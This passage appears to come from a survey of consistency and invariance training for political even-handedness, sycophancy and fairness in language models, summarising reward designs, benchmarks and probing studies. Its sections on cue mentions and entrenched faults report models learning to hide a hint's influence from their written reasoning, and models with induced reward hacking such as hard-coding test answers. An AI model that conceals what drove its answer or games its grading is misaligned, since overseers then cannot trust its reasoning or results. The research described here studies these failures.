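One result fits this objection. When the prompt told models to argue a position, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest scores on both helpfulness (99.5%) and Sentiment Consistency (71.0%). But high helpfulness did not guarantee symmetry. On the same prompts, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 92.1% on helpfulness and only 29.8% on Sentiment Consistency.

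Helpfulness Consistency does not measure consistency, because it averages the ratings of separate answers. A model that scores 100% on left-wing subjects and 50% on right-wing ones gets 75%, the same as a model that scores 75% on both. A very high average does limit the possible gap. At 95%, the two sides can differ by at most 10 points, but at GPT-5.5's 76.3% they could differ by 47.

### The training rewards

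Political Consistency Training is Phan and colleagues' method for improving both scores. They selected about 500 topics with a clear left–right divide from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. From these they made two sets of 500 prompts and used both in a single GRPO run on Qwen3-14B, an open model. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers during training.

The first set contains one-sided questions, such as how good strict gun laws are for public safety. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 5. Refusals and heavy hedging earn negative rewards, while a direct answer with specific evidence earns 1. Answers that also address strong counterarguments in a measured tone earn the top reward of 2. Hyperbole rules out the top reward, so this objective already discourages the most uncritical advocacy.

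The second set asks open questions, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". Before training, Gemini wrote two reference answers to each question, called anchors, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The judge places the model's answer on a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor). It also rates from 0 to 2 whether the answer reaches a real conclusion. Each rating becomes a number of points, and the reward is their product:

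| | Balanced (4 points) | Slightly tilted (2 points) | Strongly tilted (1 point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conclusion (3 points) | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Fence-sitting (1 point) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Empty or broken (0 points) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Phan and colleagues multiply the points instead of adding them, so a slightly tilted answer with a real conclusion scores 6 and a balanced fence-sitting answer scores 4. Under addition, both would have scored 5. An empty but balanced answer scores 0 instead of the 4 it would have kept under addition, which removes the reward for the easiest way to look neutral. Balanced fence-sitting still scores higher than a substantive but strongly tilted answer, which gets 3.

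Phan and colleagues state that training on either set alone leads the model into one of the two shortcuts, but they give no scores for a model trained that way, so the cause of their results is uncertain. The untrained Qwen3-14B was often unhelpful, and some of its asymmetry probably came from helping one side and hedging with the other. Training it to help everyone could have removed much of that asymmetry without the anchors.

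### Large gains on both measures

Training raised Sentiment Consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The small trained model scored higher on both measures than every commercial model in the main comparison, which covered the leading models of spring 2026. The best of those, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The next table adds results on Anthropic's paired prompts.

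| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

GPT-5.5, which was not the training judge, graded these answers, so the gains do not come only from overfitting to that judge. Three other judges also gave the trained model the highest average of the two scores, although DeepSeek V4 Pro scored its Sentiment Consistency at only 45.2%.

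The helpfulness training prompts use one of the five test phrasings, "Tell me how good X is", and Phan and colleagues don't describe removing test subjects from the training topics. But Sentiment Consistency rose by a similar amount on phrasings not used in training. For example, it rose from 20.2% to 60.5% on requests to argue a position.

A score of 61.5% also means that many of the trained model's pairs were still biased. If "slight bias" counts as half marks, between 38% and 77% of them contained a detectable asymmetry, compared with 79% to 100% for the untrained model.

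### Why the scores disagree

GPT-5.5 passed 90% of Anthropic's pairs but scored 38.0% on Sentiment Consistency. These results are compatible because Anthropic's judge compares helpfulness, and two answers can be similarly helpful even if one says a politician "noted" something and the other says a politician "claimed" it. The untrained Qwen3-14B gave rather unhelpful answers on the other test but still passed 82% of Anthropic's pairs, perhaps because its answers to both sides were often equally unhelpful.

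Some of the gap between 90% and 38% also comes from how strict each test is. Anthropic observes that adding criteria makes any model look less even-handed. Almost no pair of answers would pass if both had to use "although" in the same place, while a test of length alone would miss one-sided persuasion. Phan and colleagues' judge checks for 38 techniques and deducts marks for subtle differences, so the gap does not show that most of the pairs that passed Anthropic's test hide serious bias.

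A repeat of a newspaper's test shows more clearly how a model can give both sides of a political question and still favor one. *The Washington Post* had asked chatbots political questions and counted how often they gave arguments from both sides. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% of its answers and only the left-wing side in 43%. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 forum post, repeated the test with changes that included removing the instruction to answer in 30 words or fewer. GPT-5.5 then gave both sides in 81.1% of its answers. But other language models scored the answers more closely and rated 72.6% as showing some preference for the left-wing arguments.

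A developer who checked only whether both sides appear would call GPT-5.5 balanced most of the time, although its answers usually favoured one side. The same rescoring found a leftward preference in 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers, all of which included both sides. This is direct evidence that an answer can include both sides and still favour one, though the test did not involve invariance training and relied mainly on models as judges.

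Phan and colleagues also tested whether instructions could replace training. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the system prompt on political even-handedness that Anthropic uses in its own chat application:

| Claude Opus 4.7 | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| With the system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

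The instructions made the answers more alike and less helpful by nearly equal amounts, which resembles the shortcut of making every answer equally cautious. But part of the loss comes from conflicting standards of helpfulness. Anthropic's prompt includes an instruction to end persuasive writing with opposing perspectives, while Phan and colleagues' helpfulness judge gives lower scores to answers that discuss opposing views at length. A reader who prefers to see the other side might not find these answers worse.

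### Anchors in place of the other side

Unlike the invariance objectives in earlier sections, the sentiment objective never compares answers across the two sides. The judge receives an answer about Nancy Pelosi and two slanted answers about her, but no answer about a comparable Republican. Any consistency between the answers about the two politicians has to come from making each answer neutral on its own.

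This means developers don't have to find a fair counterpart for every topic, which can be difficult. Phan and colleagues' test pairs drag shows with beauty pageants and empathy with logic, and a model might reasonably describe the two halves of such pairs differently. But anchors make the definition of balance depend on another model's writing. Suppose Gemini's left anchor praises a politician mildly and its right anchor condemns her harshly. The midpoint is then mildly negative. If the anchors for her opponent praise and condemn him equally strongly, his midpoint is neutral. The model being trained could earn the full reward for both answers while treating the two politicians differently.

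Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would inherit any systematic asymmetry in the anchors, so they audited four models as possible anchor writers. The two anchors differed strongly in 94.4% of Gemini's pairs but only 11.7% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 also occasionally refused or resisted the instruction to lean right. The researchers checked that the anchors differed and leaned in the intended directions, but not that the two sides' anchors were equally far from neutral. The main results are somewhat reassuring, because the trained model did much better on the final test, which compares the two sides directly.

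### Valuing lives and choosing policies

Phan and colleagues ran two forced-choice tests, which leave no room for style and do not resemble the training prompts. If training had changed only how the model writes, its choices on these tests should have stayed the same.

The first asks the model to choose between outcomes for different groups, such as saving some number of lives in one group or another. The researchers use many such choices to estimate how many people in one group the model treats as worth one person in a reference group. They report the average distance from equality on a logarithmic scale, which the next table converts into ratios, where 1 means equal value.

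| Groups (reference group) | Typical ratio before training | Typical ratio after training |
|---|---|---|
| Race (white people) | 38 | 3.3 |
| Political orientation (moderates) | 28 | 4.8 |
| Religion (atheists) | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Public figures (the model itself) | 35 | 15 |

Before training, the model valued white people more than any other racial group. Training brought the values of all the other groups much closer to equality, but a typical ratio of 3.3 is still far from equal treatment.

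In the second test, the model repeatedly chose between two policies for the American government, drawn from a list of 136. The researchers placed it on an axis derived from simulated choices by American politicians, on which Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Training moved the model closer to the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0, but it remained on the left, at the same position as Claude Opus 4.7.

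These results are evidence that the training changed more than the surface. The model answered the policy questions with a single letter, so its hedging and tone could not have affected the outcome. The shift in policy choices is perhaps less surprising than the shift in how the model valued lives, because the training rewarded balanced conclusions on many of the same policy issues. The valuations of lives were less closely related to anything in the training.

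Phan and colleagues did not train a comparison model with the same method on unrelated prompts, so some of the change they measured may come from reinforcement learning in general. Forced-choice results can also differ from written answers. Demir and colleagues' Response Matching model did well on forced-choice tests but poorly in free text. A model that values lives more equally may still write more sympathetically about some groups than others.

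### False balance

Matching political answers is wrong if the facts favour one side, because it erases a warranted difference. Journalists call this false balance, which means presenting a well-supported view and a fringe view as equally credible.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* gives several examples from *The Washington Post*'s questions. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and the newspaper treated "yes" as the right-wing answer, though most Republicans would reject it. Dropping questions where one of the two answers had little support in its own party cut GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers from 34.0% to 15.8%. The piece also gives the example of tariffs, arguing that scepticism about them is not in itself a left-wing bias because there is ample evidence of their harms, which most Republicans used to cite.

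Phan and colleagues list false balance as a manipulation technique, but their reward can encourage it. Suppose an accurate answer about tariffs states that most of the evidence shows they are harmful, and the judge places it slightly closer to the left anchor. That answer earns 6, while a less accurate answer that gives both sides equal credit earns 12. A careful judge might avoid this by treating the accurate answer as balanced, so the outcome depends on how the judge reconciles the two instructions.

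Phan and colleagues reply that their objective targets only the contested gap between left-wing and right-wing framings and leaves consensus positions alone. They also told Gemini not to make false claims in the anchors, so in principle the midpoint lies between two truthful accounts. They concede that the midpoint is not always the consensus position, and suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who deliberate on policy. But an assembly can also be wrong about facts.

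The reply is reasonable for disputes about values, such as how to weigh liberty against safety. It is weaker for disputes about evidence, because a finding can be well established among researchers and still be politically contested. Phan and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. If some of that lean reflects accurate beliefs, removing all of it would make the model less accurate. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude are better on this point because they call for factual accuracy on every topic and multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking.

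The helpfulness objective creates a related risk because an answer needs specific evidence, such as statistics, dates or court cases, to earn a positive reward, but the judge's rubric doesn't require that evidence to be true. When one side has strong studies to cite and the other has few, the easiest way to make the answers look equally well supported is to use weak evidence for the second side or invent some. Two answers could then match in length, confidence and number of statistics while only one is reliable. Phan and colleagues report no test of factual accuracy, so it is unknown whether this happened. Fact-checking the trained model's answers would settle the question and would be a better test of substance than more consistency scores.

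### Learning even-handedness from slanted examples

Political Consistency Training needs a judge that can recognise balance. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) considers a harder case, in which all the available training examples are slanted. The method labels each training prompt with the perspective of whoever will evaluate the answer, such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative". The developers then give the trained model a label that did not appear in training, "unbiased", and hope that the model will generalise from the others.

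They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the training answers from four political perspectives. Answers written under a progressive label were strong for progressive requests and weak for conservative ones, and those written under a conservative label were the reverse. The bias in the data was therefore largely a difference in effort. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these answers and tested it on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

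| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted data, no labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Slanted data, shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Slanted data, correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| No extra training | 82.0% | 8.7% |

The shuffled labels made no difference, so the improvement came from the labels' content and not from the extra text. Hedging also became more equal between the two sides. But the method recovered only about half of the even-handedness lost to the slanted data. A developer who could leave out that data would have a more even-handed model, though one that refused more often. Harris and colleagues point out that the untrained model never saw the slanted data, so its score does not address their main question of whether labels can restore even-handedness when the training data is biased. They also warn that Claude models both wrote the training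 answers and graded the results, so the judge may favour the style of its own family.

The low score without labels may reflect inconsistent answer quality rather than a political lean. That model was trained on an unlabeled mixture of strong and weak answers. If it gave strong answers to a random half of the prompts, the two sides of a pair would match about 50% of the time, almost exactly as observed. The correct labels may have helped mainly by making answer quality more consistent. An even-handedness score counts a mismatched pair as a failure whichever side got the better answer, so it can't distinguish a consistent preference for one side from inconsistency.

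## Training a model to ignore a cue, and what it stops saying

Phan and colleagues had to commission slanted answers to define the political middle. The approach can be simpler for sycophancy, the tendency to drift towards a user's stated opinion. Developers can delete the opinion from the prompt and use the model's answer as the target for the version with the opinion. This is the usual form of consistency training. The two arms are the same question with and without a cue, which is extra text that points to one answer, often a wrong one.

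The most important surface feature here is whether the model mentions the cue, because developers read a model's written reasoning to find out what influenced its answer. If training teaches the model not to mention a cue that still changes its answer, the reasoning looks unbiased even though the cue still biases the answer.

### Training on the answer to the plain question

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, give an example of a hint that changed a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Asked a multiple-choice question about oil spills, GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned that spills usually reduce the supply of nutrients, and chose A. When the prompt hinted at B, the model argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients, and chose B without mentioning the hint.

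Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) works in three steps:

1. Ask the model the plain question and save its whole answer, including the reasoning.
2. Add a hint at a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved answer to the hinted question.

If $x$ is the plain question, $x'$ the hinted one and $y$ the answer that the original model gave to $x$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x').$$

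In the example, the model learns to give the argument about lost nutrients and choose A even when the user favours B. Nobody has to know which option is correct. The hint sometimes points to the correct option, so the model learns to ignore hints rather than contradict them.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 examples containing one kind of cue, a user suggesting an answer, then tested it on different sets of questions. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. They trained the control model on its own answers to questions without cues.

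| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| An earlier example has the wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks the answer | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Someone argues for the answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect fell by 86% for the trained cue and by 37% for the others. The second figure is larger than the 16% reduction Garg and colleagues found for identity words left out of training. Varied wording helped, since the reduction for the other cues was only 20% when every training hint used the same phrasing. But reversing the order of two options still changed the model's answer about as often as before. A list always has an order, so there is no version without the cue to learn from. Training also did not make the model's answers more stable when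 the same question was rephrased.

These are changes in the model's decisions, which is evidence that consistency training affects more than style. But on tasks where the correct response was to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, so the model had begun to ignore some text it needed.

### Matching the model's internal activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method of their own, Activation Consistency Training (ACT). It acts on the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of the model reads and updates at every position in the text. Write $h_{\theta,l,t}(x)$ for those numbers at layer $l$ and position $t$, and $\theta_0$ for the model before training. The loss is

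$$L_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{l,t}\,\big\| h_{\theta,l,t}(x') - h_{\theta_0,l,t}(x) \big\|^2.$$

The average covers every layer, but only the text at the end that both prompts share. If the hint comes first, for instance, the model learns to process the question after it as though the hint were absent. The loss applies only to prompts, so the model never trains on a written answer.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked the idea by copying activations from the plain prompt into the model while it read the hinted one. This raised the share of questions on which Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, avoided the hinted wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Training achieved less than copying, but both methods helped:

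| Model | Avoided the hinted answer before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Models with similar scores had changed in different ways internally. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the answers to the two prompts more alike but moved the model's activations on those prompts further apart. Later work, such as *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), adds consistency losses on the attention and MLP layers.

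### Silence about a hint that still works

A saved answer to a plain question can't mention a hint, because the question didn't contain one. Suppose the model replies to the hinted oil question, "You suggested B, but spills usually reduce nutrients, so the answer is A." The reply shows that the model noticed the hint and wasn't misled by it. BCT still penalises the reply, because "You suggested B" is not in the saved answer. The loss therefore teaches the model both to resist the hint and to say nothing about it, and it may learn one better than the other.

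Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested whether the two diverge. They used BCT to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on 2,048 questions. The cue was an argument for a wrong answer, presented as something the user had read. They then tested the models with that cue and five others on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Before training and without any cue, the models answered 11% to 13% correctly.

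A question counted as switched if the model gave the hinted answer with the cue but not without it. For switched questions, the researchers measured how often the response contained anything that would make no sense without the cue.

BCT reduced switching on the trained cue in both models. On the untrained cues, it reduced average switching in Llama but not significantly in GPT-OSS. Yet when a cue still switched their answers, both models mentioned it substantially less often, both for the trained cue and on average for the others. Imran and colleagues present these rates only in charts, so the exact size of the drop is unclear. Control models, which went through the same training with two copies of the plain question in place of a pair, mentioned cues about as often as the original models, so the drop came from the consistency objective and not from fine-tuning in general.

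This is direct evidence of surface matching. After training, the model's response to a hinted question reads more like its response to a plain one, even where the hint has changed the answer. Leaving out the hint may be easier to learn than resisting it. Every training example rewards the omission in the same way, whereas resisting a hint requires the model to have an answer of its own, and on questions this hard it often has none. Imran and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of their test questions is also why BCT reduced switching less in their experiments than in those of Chua and colleagues.

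The loss of these mentions matters only for a model that mentioned cues in the first place. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that had followed a cue, and for most kinds of cue they found no mention of it. When a user had suggested the answer, the rate at which GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned the suggestion also fell, but only from 4% before training to 0% after BCT.

### Whether counting only switched questions exaggerates the loss

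Training changes which questions switch, so the mention rates before and after it describe different sets of questions. Suppose 100 questions switch before training, and the model mentions the cue on 60 of them. Training then stops the switch on 50 of those 60 and on 10 of the other 40. The model now mentions the cue on 10 of the 40 questions that still switch, so the mention rate has fallen from 60% to 25%, even though the model still mentions the cue on every remaining question where it did before.

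Chance adds a second distortion, because Imran and colleagues sampled only one response to each version. A model guessing at random among five options would switch to the hinted answer on 16% of questions ($0.8 \times 0.2$) without noticing the cue. On those questions, the model conceals nothing by not mentioning the cue. If training removes real influence and leaves the chance switches, the mention rate can fall for that reason alone. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes influence with chance. But guessing would produce as many switches away from the hinted answer as toward it, and switches away were comparatively rare, so chance probably accounts for a minority of the switches toward it.

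Two results suggest that the changing set of questions does not explain the whole drop. On Llama's untrained cues, BCT and the alternative method described below reduced switching by about the same amount, but only BCT reduced mention. If reducing switching were enough to lower the mention rate, both methods should have lowered it. In GPT-OSS, average switching on the untrained cues did not fall significantly, so few questions dropped out of the switched set to distort the comparison. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the average combines a large rise in switching on one cue with changes on four others, and the set of switched questions could have changed considerably without a significant fall in the average.

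A cleaner test would sample each question many times before and after training, and compare how often the model mentions the cue only on questions where the cue clearly changes the answer both times. The definition of a mention also needs to be stricter. In a 2026 forum post about the method, Imran and colleagues point out that the definition counts any engagement with the cue, including remarks from which an ordinary reader would learn nothing, so the practical loss may be smaller than the measured one.

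### Matching only the rate of an outcome

Their alternative, Rate Matching Consistency Training, leaves the wording alone and compares how often each version of a question produces a chosen outcome. Let $T$ be 1 if a sampled response gives the hinted answer and 0 if it does not. Let $p$ be the share of 128 samples that give it when the cue is present, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share when it is absent. Each sample with the cue earns the reward

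$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p).$$

Suppose the hinted answer appears 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A sample that gives the hinted answer earns $-(0.40 - 0.05)(1 - 0.40) = -0.21$, and a sample that gives any other answer earns $-(0.40 - 0.05)(0 - 0.40) = +0.14$. The rewards average zero over the 128 samples, so they only shift probability from the hinted answer to other answers. When the two rates are equal, every reward is zero.

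GRPO then trains the model on these rewards to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}(p - p_{\text{ref}})^2$ for each question separately, so a gap on one question can't cancel an opposite gap on another. The reward depends only on the final answer, so writing "You suggested B, but" doesn't lower it.

Rate Matching reduced switching less than BCT did on the trained cue. On the untrained cues, it did as well as BCT in Llama and better in GPT-OSS, where BCT had made the model much more likely to defend a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. With Rate Matching, neither model mentioned any untrained cue significantly less often, and GPT-OSS mentioned them more often on average.

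Rate Matching did reduce how often GPT-OSS mentioned its trained cue. A reward for outcomes can still discourage mention. If nearly all the samples that follow the hint also discuss it, and few of the others do, penalising the samples that follow it also penalises discussion. In a second experiment, which trained on two cues, Rate Matching again reduced mention, though much less than BCT.

Rate Matching needed only 64 training questions, but with 128 samples for each version it used about four times as much computing power as BCT. In the post, Imran and colleagues advise against including consistency training in standard model training for now. A model may learn to look consistent on the kinds of prompts developers train and test on while keeping the fault on other prompts, and developers would then trust it too much.

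### When the reference answer already has the fault

All these methods take the model's own behaviour as the standard, so any faults in that behaviour carry over. Suppose a model shows some fault in 10% of its answers to one version of a prompt and 60% to the other. Training the second to match the first removes most of the fault. If the rates are 60% and 10%, the same training spreads the fault to the second version. If both are 60%, the model is already consistent, and the training does nothing to reduce the fault.

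Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, looked at what happens to models that start with a fault. They fine-tuned seven open models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, to have one of four:

- **Reward hacking**, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded, for example by hard-coding the answers to the tests.
- **Emergent misalignment**, in which training on risky financial advice makes a model harmful more generally.
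- **Spurious correlation**, here a learned link between the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review and a high rating.
- **Sycophancy**, here confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

They then applied seven consistency methods: BCT, ACT and five label-generation methods. In the label-generation methods, the model writes its own answers, selects, scores or revises them by some test of agreement or quality, and then trains on the result. One keeps whichever of three answers the model assigns the highest probability. Africa and Mani report 602 runs, but the runs in their tables add up to 682. The table gives the average percentage-point change in how often the fault appeared, for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

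| Induced fault | Label-generation methods | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Results varied widely between runs, so the direction of change is more reliable than the averages. Across all seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and sycophancy in only 25%. The label-generation methods did not systematically change reliance on the spurious correlation, and neither BCT nor ACT changed it significantly.

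Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training erodes faults that vary but preserves stable ones. Their reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways, while their sycophantic models followed a rigid template of validation and praise. Selecting answers can also strengthen a stable fault. If half of a model's answers agree with a mistaken user, and those answers always score higher, keeping the highest-scoring of three raises agreement to $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%. In most of their tests, though, scores were only weakly related to whether an answer showed the fault. Training on a single answer with no selection reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy nearly unchanged. Much of the fall in reward hacking therefore seems to come from self-training itself, and the rise in sycophancy at least partly from selecting and revising answers.

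Irpan and colleagues found the opposite for sycophancy because they started from ordinary models, which usually answer well when no opinion is present. They warn that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, and in their experiments on harmful requests they kept only the prompts the model had originally refused. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to this difference in starting points, saying that their models' answers to clean prompts often already contained the fault. Their comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B fits this explanation. The label-generation methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the version without instruction training and lowered it by 0.2 points in the version with it.

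The explanation is less convincing for BCT and ACT. The clean prompt in Africa and Mani's example asks for a greatest common divisor and states no opinion, so the model has nothing to agree with. Damage to the models may be part of the cause. After BCT or ACT, they scored 26% to 28% on MMLU, a four-option general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% after the label-generation methods. A model scoring near chance may be unable to cheat cleverly or to correct a user's arithmetic, which would lower reward hacking and raise sycophancy at the same time. Model size also matters, as reward hacking rose in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by 23 points on average.

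### Which lessons carry over to fairness

None of these experiments involved social groups. The cues pointed to options in multiple-choice tests, and Africa and Mani planted the faults they studied. Consistency training did not reliably weaken the planted fault most like a stereotype, the link between "ambiance" and a high rating.

The point about the reference answer does apply to fairness, where it causes more difficulty. A hinted question has a plain version to use as the standard, but a man's question is not the plain version of a woman's. The earlier loan chatbot recommends applying in 80% of answers about a man and 50% of answers about a woman. BCT could train the woman's answers towards the man's, or the reverse, and the loss would be equally low whether both rates ended at 80% or at 50%.

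Rate Matching can work without a reference arm by pulling both rates towards their average, 65%. An answer telling the man to apply would then earn $-(0.80 - 0.65)(1 - 0.80) = -0.03$, and one telling him to wait would earn $+0.12$. If applying is the right advice, the method closes the gap partly by making his advice worse. Developers could target the higher rate instead, but only if they already know which advice is better.

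Removing gender from the prompt would give a neutral reference, though Nam and Demszky's identical teacher ratings show how this can fail. Names, dialect and life history are harder to remove than a sentence suggesting answer B. BCT did little to reduce the influence of the one cue that the researchers could not remove.

When a model stops mentioning a cue, the effect is harder to judge if the cue is gender than if it is a hint. A model that has followed a hint is being usefully honest when it says so. When a model answers a woman's question about mortgages, a remark about what women prefer can itself be the unfair treatment, and training that removes the remark does some good. But the remark also shows the reader that gender has influenced the advice. A model trained on whole answers to a gender-neutral prompt could drop the remark and keep the same advice, and judges who see one answer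 at a time, as Demir and colleagues' judges do, would then give it a better score.

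## What invariance training changes inside the model

A chatbot that stops mentioning what women prefer but still gives the same advice has changed less than it appears to. Researchers can look for such cases in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. If information about the user's gender is still there after training and still affects the advice, the fairness may be superficial. But a model can represent a user's gender without using it, and sometimes it needs that information. Most of the evidence comes from small models or from debiasing methods other than invariance training.

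### What a probe measures

To check whether a layer's activations reveal gender, researchers run prompts from equal numbers of women and men through the model and save the activations. Without changing the model, they train a probe to predict gender from the saved activations and test it on new prompts. Accuracy near 50% means this kind of probe could not predict gender from the layer, and 95% means it could.

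A probe's high accuracy can also come from its own learning. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang had devised. One probe learned to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A control probe learned labels that the researchers had assigned to words at random, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. ELMo could not have learned these labels, but the control probe memorised the label for each word and was 96.3% accurate at ELMo's lowest layer, against 93.7% for the first probe.

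Voita and Titov's alternative is to count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0.07 bits at 95%. In the simpler of their two versions, the sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to encode the next block, and repeat. With $K$ possible labels, $n$ examples and a first block of $t_1$ labels, the total is

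$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=t_1+1}^{n} \log_2 p_i(y_i \mid h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the activation for example $i$, $y_i$ is its label, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on all earlier blocks.

Suppose that probes trained on 1,000 people predict gender equally well from two models, but learn faster from model A. The table shows the probability the probe gives each correct label and the resulting loss.

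| Labels sent | Model A | Bits | Model B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 50% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 101–200 | 90% | 15 | 60% | 74 |
| 201–400 | 95% | 15 | 70% | 103 |
| 401–1,000 | 95% | 44 | 80% | 193 |
| Total | | 174 | | 470 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 1,000 bits. Dividing 1,000 by each model's total gives a compression of 5.7 for model A and 2.1 for model B, so gender is easier to extract from A. In ELMo's next layer up, the real and control probes had fairly similar accuracies, 97.5% and 91.9%, but the control labels took more than five times as many bits to encode.

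### Gender left in word vectors

The best-known case of superficial debiasing involves word vectors. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods that define a word's gender bias as how far its vector points along the direction from "she" to "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the component along this direction from already trained vectors for words that should be neutral. Zhao and colleagues trained new vectors that concentrated gender in one coordinate, which users could then drop. Both methods greatly reduced bias by this definition.

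Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words with the strongest original bias towards each gender and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested whether it could predict the original bias of 4,000 others.

| Test | Removing the direction | Dropping the coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender, before | 99.9% | 100% |
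| Clusters that match gender, after | 92.5% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy, before | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Classifier accuracy, after | 88.9% | 96.5% |

Much remains because the first method removes only each neutral word's component along the gender direction. If $g$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the method replaces each neutral word $w$ with $w - (w \cdot g)g$. Before any rescaling, this reduces the squared distance between two such words, $u$ and $w$, by $((u - w) \cdot g)^2$. "Nurse" and "receptionist" had similar gender components, so the reduction is small and they stay close together. "Nurse" is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours are still words that people associate with women.

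Neither method trained a model to behave the same on two arms, although the first required neutral words to be equally far from "he" and "she". The experiment is direct evidence that a bias score can fall sharply while most of the information it was meant to track remains. Gonen and Goldberg argue that a CV-screening system could still learn to favour men from such vectors, but they did not build one. The closest result for an invariance method comes from Hall Maudslay and colleagues, who trained word vectors on text with swapped genders. The words clustered much less by gender, but a classifier could still recover most of the old associations.

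### Debiasing that makes a bias easier to extract

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that debiasing can even increase the information a probe finds. They studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often learn to answer yes whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that relies on this shortcut accepts it.

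The debiasing methods in the study train a deliberately weak model to learn the shortcut, then use its predictions to steer the main model away from it. One method multiplies the main model's loss on each example by $(1 - p_b)^\gamma$, where $p_b$ is the weak model's probability for the correct answer. With $\gamma = 2$, an example has a weight of 0.01 when $p_b$ is 0.9 and 0.64 when $p_b$ is 0.2. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut fails.

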